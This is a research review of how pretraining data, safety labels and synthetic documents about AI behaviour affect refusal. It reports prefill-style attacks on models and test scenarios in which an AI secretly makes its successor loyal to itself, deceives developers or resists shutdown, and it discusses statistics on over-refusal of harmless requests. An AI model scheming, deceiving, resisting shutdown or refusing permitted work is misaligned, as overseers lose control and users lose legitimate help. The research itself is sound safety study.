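A model could also learn to judge text as it writes. The main experiment in *Beyond Safe Data* tested this with a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. Li and colleagues cut the documents in an educational web collection into short segments and had a small classifier rate each one. They inserted the label "Safe" after each safe segment, and "Unsafe", the type of harm and an end-of-text token after each unsafe one. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this labelled text.

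A variant also added a short hint after each label about what the next segment would contain. On harmful texts to complete, the base models had these attack success rates:

| Base model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No labels | 9.89% |
| Safety labels | 2.92% |
| Safety labels and hints | 1.01% |

The labels alone cut the rate by about 70%, and the labels and hints together cut it by about 90%. But the end-of-text token makes it hard to tell what the model learned. In training, the text ended after every segment labelled "Unsafe", so the model may simply stop once it has produced that label. In the cleaning example, it might write "vinegar", label the sentence unsafe and stop without giving a warning. The model can also write a whole unsafe segment before it produces the label, so whether an attack counts as successful depends on how much the model wrote before it stopped.

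The researcher could easily learn more by separately counting replies that stop early, replies that continue safely, and replies that continue harmfully. The researcher could also block the end-of-text token so that the model has to continue. If it continues with a warning, the model has learned more than when to stop. If the model goes back to recommending vinegar, the low attack success rate came mostly from replies stopping early.

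Maini and colleagues used the same set of harmful openings, but their model with standard pretraining had an attack success rate of 44%, compared with 9.89% for the equivalent model here. The pretraining text differed, and the two teams may have generated or judged the replies differently. The 11% and 2.92% rates are therefore meaningful only relative to their own baselines, and they don't show that labels work better than refusals and moral lessons.

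What happened after post-training is more informative about how deep the habit went. Li and colleagues trained four chat models, with labels in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. They then wrote the first few characters of a harmful reply and let each model continue, which makes refusing much harder. The judge found unsafe replies in the following share of cases:

| | No labels in post-training | Labels in post-training |
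|---|---|---|
| No labels in pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Labels in pretraining | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining alone made no difference once the model had been through ordinary post-training. Combined with labels in post-training, they cut the remaining failures by more than half, so they had an effect that the first column doesn't show. Part of that effect seems to be better recognition of unsafe replies. When classifying replies, the model with labels in both stages caught 91% of the unsafe ones, with slightly more false alarms, compared with 80% for the model with labels only in post-training.

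This makes it harder to use chat models to measure what a model learned in pretraining. A researcher who tested only the models in the first column would conclude that they had learned nothing from the labels, because ordinary post-training had not trained them to use the labels.

Li and colleagues also argue that safe pretraining data doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. They built an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects and trained 135-million-parameter models on it. One model saw texts that went from a drug to its harmful effect, much as a person might read that bleach and ammonia produce chloramines, but none that went from a harmful effect back to the drug that causes it. After post-training, the model refused direct requests for a drug that would cause harm. But when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, it named a correct drug in 31% of cases. Removing every mention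 of harmful effects reduced that rate to nearly zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. The models are tiny and the world is simple, but the result illustrates why removing harmful text differs from teaching a model to refuse.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested a broader form of the idea that a base model imitates the character in the prompt. If AI assistants in the training data usually deceive people or resist shutdown, a model playing an AI assistant may do the same. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

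The test had 4,174 questions. Each one described a situation, told the model that it was an AI, and offered two actions. For example, the model might be designing its own successor, and could either give it the goals its developers had specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model chose the bad action:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
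|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers generated the added documents from the test questions, so the model was in effect trained on reworded answers. For each of the 2,671 questions in the first column, the training data included an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation, took the good action and explained why it had avoided the bad one.

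The researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 held-out questions, which came from a textbook, yet the score on them still fell from 40% to 6%. Memorising answers to particular questions therefore can't be the main explanation. But the held-out questions are similar to the others. The same language model wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both cover standard AI safety concerns, such as deception and the pursuit of power. A model could do well on either set by simply choosing the option in which the AI defers to its developers.

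Other results in the paper suggest that it matters how closely the added documents resemble the test. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents based on the questions. The researchers say the main reason may be that those documents are similar to the test, though stories also contain a lot of plot and scenery. The added documents made little difference to traits such as extraversion on a general personality questionnaire, and they did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

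The starting score of 45% may also reflect weak preferences more than a real inclination to misbehave. With two options, a model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position of all the models they compared. The added documents clearly gave the model a preference, but they may not have corrected a bad one.

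The timing of the documents also affects the score. When the researchers left them out of most of the training and added 500 million tokens of them at the end, the score on the matching questions fell to 0.9%, lower than with 11 times as many tokens spread throughout. After post-training, with no special instruction to behave well, the model that saw the documents late scored higher (15.2%) than the one that saw them throughout (13.2%), while the model trained on ordinary text scored 34.9%. Chang and colleagues found that what a model gains from a passage fades as training continues, so a test given right after the last document probably overstates the lasting effect, and the scores after post-training are better evidence of it.

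Even then, the test measures how the model chooses between two written options, not how it responds to a request. A model might pick the honest action from a list and still help a user who asks it to hide a mistake from its developers. To test refusal, the researcher could turn the held-out situations into requests like that one, mix in harmless requests about the same subjects, and let the model write its own replies.

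## Whether refusal learned from a few examples generalises

A model that rarely refuses by default may still quickly learn to refuse. In a few-shot refusal test, the researcher gives the model a few example refusals and measures whether it refuses new requests of the same kind. Suppose the examples are refusals to help someone mix bleach with vinegar, or with a glass cleaner that contains ammonia. A model that learned in pretraining why these mixtures are dangerous should also refuse to help mix bleach with toilet bowl cleaner, which is not in the examples. A model without that knowledge can rely only on the wording, and may refuse every question that contains the word "bleach".

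### Choosing the new requests

The test needs several kinds of new request, because a high refusal rate on any one of them has more than one explanation:

| Kind of request | Example | What a refusal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind, new details | Mixing bleach with toilet bowl cleaner | The model extended the examples to a new product |
| Related domain | Burning painted wood in an indoor fireplace | It learned something broader about toxic fumes |
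| Harmless look-alike | Mixing bleach with cold water | It is reacting to the word "bleach" |
| Unrelated | Writing a thank-you note | It refuses almost anything |

Refusing the new mixtures is good evidence of protective knowledge only if the model still answers the question about cold water. The right result for the related domain is less clear. A warning about painted wood would usually be better than a refusal, and a developer who wanted a narrow rule about cleaning products would count a refusal there as a mistake.

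Base models already refuse some harmful requests without any examples, so the researcher should measure refusals before and after. With $r^{H}$ for the refusal rate on new harmful requests and $r^{L}$ for the rate on look-alikes, the selective gain is

$$G = (r^{H}_{\text{after}} - r^{H}_{\text{before}}) - (r^{L}_{\text{after}} - r^{L}_{\text{before}})$$

If the examples raise refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 75%, and refusals of look-alikes from 5% to 35%, then $G = 45 - 30 = 15$ percentage points. Two thirds of the rise in refusals of harmful requests came from a general increase in refusing questions about cleaning products, whether or not they are harmful.

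The examples should include some harmless requests with ordinary answers. If every example is a refusal, a model can fit them all by refusing everything, and its failure on harmless requests that look harmful would result from the researcher's choice of examples. Researchers who train an assistant to refuse everything outside one topic face a similar difficulty. The model may learn to reject only the kinds of off-topic request it was shown, so they test it on kinds that were missing from its training.

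### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

The researcher can put example refusals in the prompt or finetune the model on them. Examples in the prompt leave the parameters unchanged, so the model's response depends on abilities it already had. This makes prompting the more direct test of what the model learned in pretraining. But a base model is very good at continuing patterns, so after four refusals in a row it is likely to refuse the next request, whatever that is. The order of the examples can matter for the same reason. It's worth repeating the test with several sets of examples in several orders and reporting how much the refusal rate varies.

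Finetuning changes the model's parameters, so it usually has a stronger and more stable effect than prompting, and it also works on small models that make poor use of a long prompt. But it could also teach the model the knowledge the test is meant to detect. Five refusals can't teach a model much chemistry, but five hundred that each explain which products react could teach it a good deal.

A learning curve can reveal a difference between models that a test at a single number of examples could miss. For example, a model pretrained with safety pages might refuse 70% of new requests after 8 examples, while a matched model pretrained without them might need 64 examples to reach that rate. If both refused 90% after 500 examples, a test with 500 would find no difference.

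### How many requests the test needs

Refusal tests are often small, and small tests are imprecise. If a model refuses a share $\hat p$ of $n$ requests, a common 95% interval for its true refusal rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval runs from about 48% to 85% for 14 refusals in 20 requests, and from about 63% to 76% for 140 in 200. Both observed rates are 70%, but 20 requests are too few to distinguish a model that refuses half of the requests from one that refuses five in six.

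Small samples are particularly misleading for harmless requests that look harmful, where the goal is zero refusals. A model that refuses none of 20 such requests could still have a true over-refusal rate of up to 16%. If it refuses none of 200, the upper limit is about 2%.

Comparing two models takes even more requests. Suppose one model refuses 14 of 20 requests and another refuses 7. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of about 29 either way, so the true difference could be from 6 to 64 points. If they refused 140 and 70 of 200 requests, the margin would shrink to about 9 points.

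These figures assume that the requests are independent. Twenty requests in ten wordings each produce 200 replies, but a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse the others. If the correlation between wordings of the same request is 0.5, the 200 replies give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval around 70% widens to 54–82%.

Testing more requests also doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. If three finetuning runs with different random seeds give refusal rates of 62%, 70% and 78%, the 95% interval for the average run is about 50% to 90%, however many requests each rate is based on. Three seeds can show little beyond whether the result is extremely unstable.

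### Refusing medical questions after filtering

Rathi and Radford ran the finetuning version on their medical models to address a practical concern. A developer who filters dangerous biology out of the pretraining data would still want the model to decline questions about it, and this might be harder to teach to a model trained on very little text about the subject.

The researchers started from the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models. They finetuned each model to give a one-sentence refusal to health questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health searches, and to answer general instructions from the Alpaca collection normally. They then gave the models held-out questions from both collections and used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the replies. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

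The description of the experiment doesn't include the number of training refusals. HealthSearchQA has about 3,000 questions, so there were at most a few thousand refusals, but that may still be far more than most people would call a few examples.

The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, while the model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer than the unfiltered model. Neither showed a notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic.

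The researchers also trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal. Token removal again did much better than the unfiltered model, which loss masking roughly matched. Document filtering did slightly worse on health questions, but this time it rarely refused ordinary instructions. The document-filtered model can therefore distinguish health questions from ordinary instructions well enough to limit a refusal token mostly to health questions. Its trouble in the main experiment seems to come from learning to write refusals as sentences, so I wouldn't take that result as proof that document filtering generally makes refusal harder to control.

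The seeds vary only the refusal training, so chance differences between the pretrained models would carry through all three runs. A ratio of two also means something different if the rates are 10% and 20% than if they are 45% and 90%. Still, token removal had an advantage with both kinds of refusal, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of how the refusals were worded or judged.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words

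Rathi and Radford give the same explanation for this result as for their probe scores. After token removal, the model can refuse medical questions just by recognising unfamiliar words, whereas the unfiltered model has to learn which subjects to refuse.

Token removal made refusal easier to teach, but loss masking did not. Neither method trains the model to predict medical words, but loss masking leaves them in the input. The signal that helps the model learn to refuse is therefore more likely to be that it has rarely had a word as input than that it was never trained to predict the word.

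Probes would not have predicted these refusal results. At 1.8 billion parameters, they separated medical from other tokens about equally well in the filtered and unfiltered models, yet the unfiltered model refused half as often, so it had the information it needed but used it less.

That leaves another possible explanation, which is that the unfiltered model had a stronger habit of answering. It had learned during chat training to give sensible answers to health questions, and finetuning had to replace those answers with refusals, whereas the token-removal model had no good answers to replace. The refusal margin from the previous section could help separate the two explanations. If the unfiltered model starts out much further towards answering, and both models' margins then shift by the same amount, the difference comes from the starting point. If the margin shifts further in the filtered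 model, refusals are easier for it to learn.

A more direct test of the familiarity explanation would be to filter out two unrelated subjects, such as medicine and car repair, and teach refusal only on medicine. If the model has learned to refuse unfamiliar words, it should also refuse questions about gearboxes. If it answers them, even badly, it must have learned something specific to medicine. Rathi and Radford expect it to refuse the gearbox questions, because they conclude from their probes that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several subjects.

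On this explanation, a model can generalise refusal well because it lacks knowledge. For example, if token removal had taken out nearly everything about household chemicals, a model that then learned from a few dozen examples to refuse questions about dangerous mixtures might refuse 90% of new ones, including questions about mixtures the examples never mentioned. It would look as if it understood the danger, but it would probably also refuse to say whether bleach is safe in a washing machine.

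The medical experiment can't show whether this happens, because it had no safe questions that resembled the ones to refuse. The models were meant to refuse every health question, and the ordinary instructions were mostly on other subjects, so the models only had to recognise the topic. The health questions were also harmless, since they stood in for dangerous biology. This suits Rathi and Radford's purpose, which is for a model to refuse when it is asked something it has no answer to. They say that separating familiar from unfamiliar is sufficient for that. A test of protective knowledge requires more, because the model has to distinguish dangerous questions from safe ones on the same subject.

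### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

If the explanation is right, the token-removal model's refusals are closer to "I don't know" than to "that's dangerous". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states behind these two kinds of refusal.

The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might use the template "How can I find the phone number for" followed by a name. In the knowledge version, the person named doesn't exist, so there is no number to find. In the safety version, the target is real and the request is inappropriate. Each version is paired with a control prompt that has nearly the same wording but that the model should answer. The researchers tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a copy of each that they had trained further on both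 kinds of refusal.

For each kind, they averaged the difference between the model's state on the refused prompt and its state on the control. This gives two directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar they are. At the layer where they agreed most, it was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models, an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so the two kinds of refusal share a lot. (The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length one, lies along their common part. Those numbers follow from the cosines by trigonometry and aren't additional evidence.)

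The more relevant result is about transfer. Son and colleagues trained linear probes to separate refused prompts from controls for one kind of refusal, then tested them on the other kind:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 95–96% |
| Safety | Safety | 82–86% |
| Safety | Knowledge | 80–86% |
| Knowledge | Safety | 58–63% |

Guessing would score 50%. A boundary learned from unanswerable questions is therefore very little help in identifying unsafe requests. This suggests that a filtered model taught to refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar wouldn't have learned much about refusing harmful requests in ordinary language. The table also fits Rathi and Radford's claim that separating familiar from unfamiliar is the easier task, since the probes scored at least about ten points higher on knowledge than on safety.

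This support is indirect. The six models are ordinary chat models and further-trained copies of them, not models pretrained with a subject such as medicine removed. The unanswerable questions used common words to describe invented people and documents, whereas a filtered model would be asked about real medical terms that were rare in its training data. Son and colleagues also kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which removed the ambiguous cases. Finally, a probe that transfers badly doesn't prove that refusal training would transfer badly too.

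Reading the refusals wouldn't settle the matter either. When Son and colleagues added either direction to a model's activations, the model generally refused more of the harmless controls, though the size of the effect varied a lot between model families. The two grounds for refusing use some of the same mechanisms in the model, and the signals that distinguish them become pronounced only in the last layers. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the training examples also fixed the wording of the refusals, so they didn't teach the models to give reasons.

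Adapting the special-token method could help show why a model refuses. Other researchers have trained models with a separate refusal token for each category of request, mainly so that they can adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it. A tester could train a model to use one token for questions with no known answer and another for dangerous requests, using only subjects that no filter touched. The tester would then ask it dangerous questions about filtered medical subjects. If the model mostly produced the first token, it would be refusing out of ignorance.

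### Learning to refuse without seeing the request

Ordinary refusal training pairs each refusal with the request it answers. Response tuning finetunes a pretrained model on replies alone, so the model learns what an assistant's replies look like but not which request leads to which reply. Models trained this way can still follow a wide range of instructions. When the replies include roughly 100 to 500 refusals, the models also learn to decline unsafe requests. Putting replies in the prompt instead of finetuning on them gives similar results.

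This design is more informative about pretraining than the usual one because finetuning never trains the model to refuse questions about weapons. If the model does refuse them, it must be using what it learned in pretraining about which requests are harmful.

The replies themselves may teach the model what to refuse, though. A refusal such as "I can't help you build a weapon, because people could get hurt" names both the subject and the reason, so a model could learn from it without having seen the request. Replacing every refusal with "I can't help with that" would remove this information. If the model still refused mainly the unsafe requests, the distinction would have to come from pretraining. The pretraining data of recent models may well contain chatbot refusals, so the comparison would also need matched models to show which pretraining text was responsible.

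A 2025 experiment went further by finetuning an assistant to state that something was bad and explain why, without showing it any refusals to help with that thing. The assistant still became more likely to refuse such help, at least under some conditions. If pretraining works similarly, safety pages that explain why mixing cleaners is dangerous could make a model more likely to refuse, even if those pages contain no refusals. But pretraining may well work differently, because finetuning an assistant to assert a belief in its own voice is quite different from training a base model on a web page that states the same belief.

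Some evidence suggests that refusals normally depend on more specific examples than other behaviours do. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers finetuned OLMo-3 7B on instruction data, identified behaviours that resulted, and scored each training example for how much it seemed to contribute to each one. Removing the highest-scoring examples affected refusal but made little difference to most other behaviours, which the post attributes to many traits being learned together as one persona.

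The two results are compatible. Stated beliefs can be enough to produce refusals, but the rest of that instruction data evidently didn't contain enough of them, or of anything else, to make up for the lost examples. A few refusal examples in a post-training set can have a large effect, so it makes sense to search a chat model's finetuning data for them before taking the model's refusals as a sign of what it learned in pretraining.

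### When the filtered text is toxic

A model is also more likely to comply with a harmful request if the prompt contains several examples of such requests with helpful answers. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data can make a model more vulnerable to this kind of few-shot prompting.

Familiarity can explain why this result looks like the opposite of the medical one, where the most thorough filter made refusal easier to teach. A medical filter leaves the model with unfamiliar words that it can learn to refuse, and a toxicity filter mostly doesn't. The same explanation reconciled the medical probes with Li and colleagues' results on toxicity.

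But resisting harmful examples and learning from refusals are different abilities, and the two findings come from different models with different filters. A fairer comparison would run both tests on both kinds of filtered model, with the same number of examples each time. If the familiarity explanation is right, refusals taught to a toxicity-filtered model should generalise worse than refusals taught to a medicine-filtered one, and the toxicity-filtered model should have particular trouble with look-alikes.

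Questions about dangerous household mixtures also use common words, so Rathi and Radford's encouraging result may not carry over to them.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor help

If a user asks how much vinegar to add to a bucket of bleach, a model might reply, "Those two give off a toxic gas, so use one or the other. For limescale, vinegar alone works well." This is a deflection, meaning the model neither refuses nor does what the user asked. In this case, a deflection is better than a bare refusal or a recipe.

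Developers now train models to give such replies. In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5. Its earlier models were trained to comply with acceptable requests and refuse others, which works badly for questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Safe-completion training scores the reply rather than the request. It rewards useful replies, which can include suggesting a safe alternative, and penalises unsafe content more heavily the more harmful it is. A model trained this way may answer a borderline question in general terms and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

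For such a model, the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Here are two invented models, each given 200 harmful requests:

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 110 |
| Safe deflection | 80 | 10 |
| Harmful help | 40 | 60 |
| Incoherent | 20 | 20 |

Model B refuses more often (55% against 30%) but also gives harmful help more often (30% against 20%), so a researcher who counted only refusals would pick the less safe model. Counting every harmless reply as a success would credit both models with their 20 incoherent replies.

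It's therefore better to report all four categories. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026), a set of 31,920 health prompts, does part of this by measuring over-refusal and safe completion separately, so a model that gives a careful partial answer scores differently from one that declines, even though neither gives dangerous advice.

The style of the training examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* splits a safety reply into a refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and preserved safety. This is probably because the refusal statement is almost the same in every example, so a model can learn to produce it in response to any alarming word, whereas a rationale has to fit the particular request. Two models compared in a few-shot test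 should therefore learn from examples written in the same style. Otherwise, a difference in false refusals may come from the examples rather than from pretraining.

### How judges miscount

Sorting replies into these categories takes a judge, usually another language model, and its mistakes can create differences that don't exist. If a judge recognises a share $s$ of the true refusals and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the other replies as refusals, a true refusal rate of $p$ will appear as

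$$p_{\text{observed}} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a model that refuses 20% of requests appears to refuse 23%. Now suppose a filtered model also refuses 20%, but the judge mistakes a quarter of its other replies for refusals because many of them are incoherent. Its observed refusal rate is 39%, and the 16-point difference between the models comes entirely from the judge's errors.

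This could matter for Rathi and Radford's comparison, because the token-removal model often wrote nonsense about medicine. But their version with the special token guards against this, because checking whether a reply contains a particular token takes no judgement. Token removal still had an advantage in that version.

Where no such shortcut exists, people can label a few hundred replies to estimate $s$ and $f$, and the researcher can then solve the equation for $p$:

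$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - f}{s - f}$$

The two rates have to be measured on each model's own replies. A judge that does well on a fluent chat model may do much worse on a small base model, and a correction based on the chat model would not remove that error. Deflections need particular care in labelling, because a judge given only the labels "refused" and "complied" has to choose one of them for each deflection. Small changes in the judge's instructions can then change the label on a large group of replies.

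### Harmless questions that look harmful

Over-refusal seems easier to judge, because any refusal of a harmless request is a mistake. Most of the difficulty is in finding good questions. *Refuse without Refusal* contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which have little in common besides the word "shoot".

XSTest, released in 2023, made this kind of contrast a standard test. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which use an alarming word in a harmless sense, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. It was useful when chat models would refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, but it is less useful now because the prompts have been public for years and developers can train on them or on close imitations. A good score may also show only that the model can distinguish two senses of a word. For protective knowledge, the better look-alikes keep the same sense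 and change a fact, such as whether bleach is mixed with vinegar or with cold water.

One way to address memorisation is to generate new questions. A later benchmark does this to test whether models that must answer from a document decline when the document is contradictory or lacks the answer. It creates its cases with 176 ways of altering a question or its source text, each at three strengths. Tests of more than 30 models found that detecting a problem and identifying it were separable skills, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results. The benchmark doesn't cover harmful requests, but the two skills could easily be separate there too. A model might detect that a question about bleach calls for caution but be unable to identify the dangerous ingredient, in which case it would refuse many safe mixtures along with the dangerous ones.

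Nobody may have checked that a sensible person would want generated questions answered. One project on military language models therefore built two sets. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions by hand, and a language model generated a larger set across 62 categories, from geospatial intelligence to drone swarms. The researchers regard the handwritten set as the most trustworthy, but with 221 questions, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 7 percentage points either way. Using two sets would also suit household chemicals. A chemist could write a couple of hundred questions to measure the over-refusal rate, and a much larger generated set could then show which products and phrasings trigger refusals.
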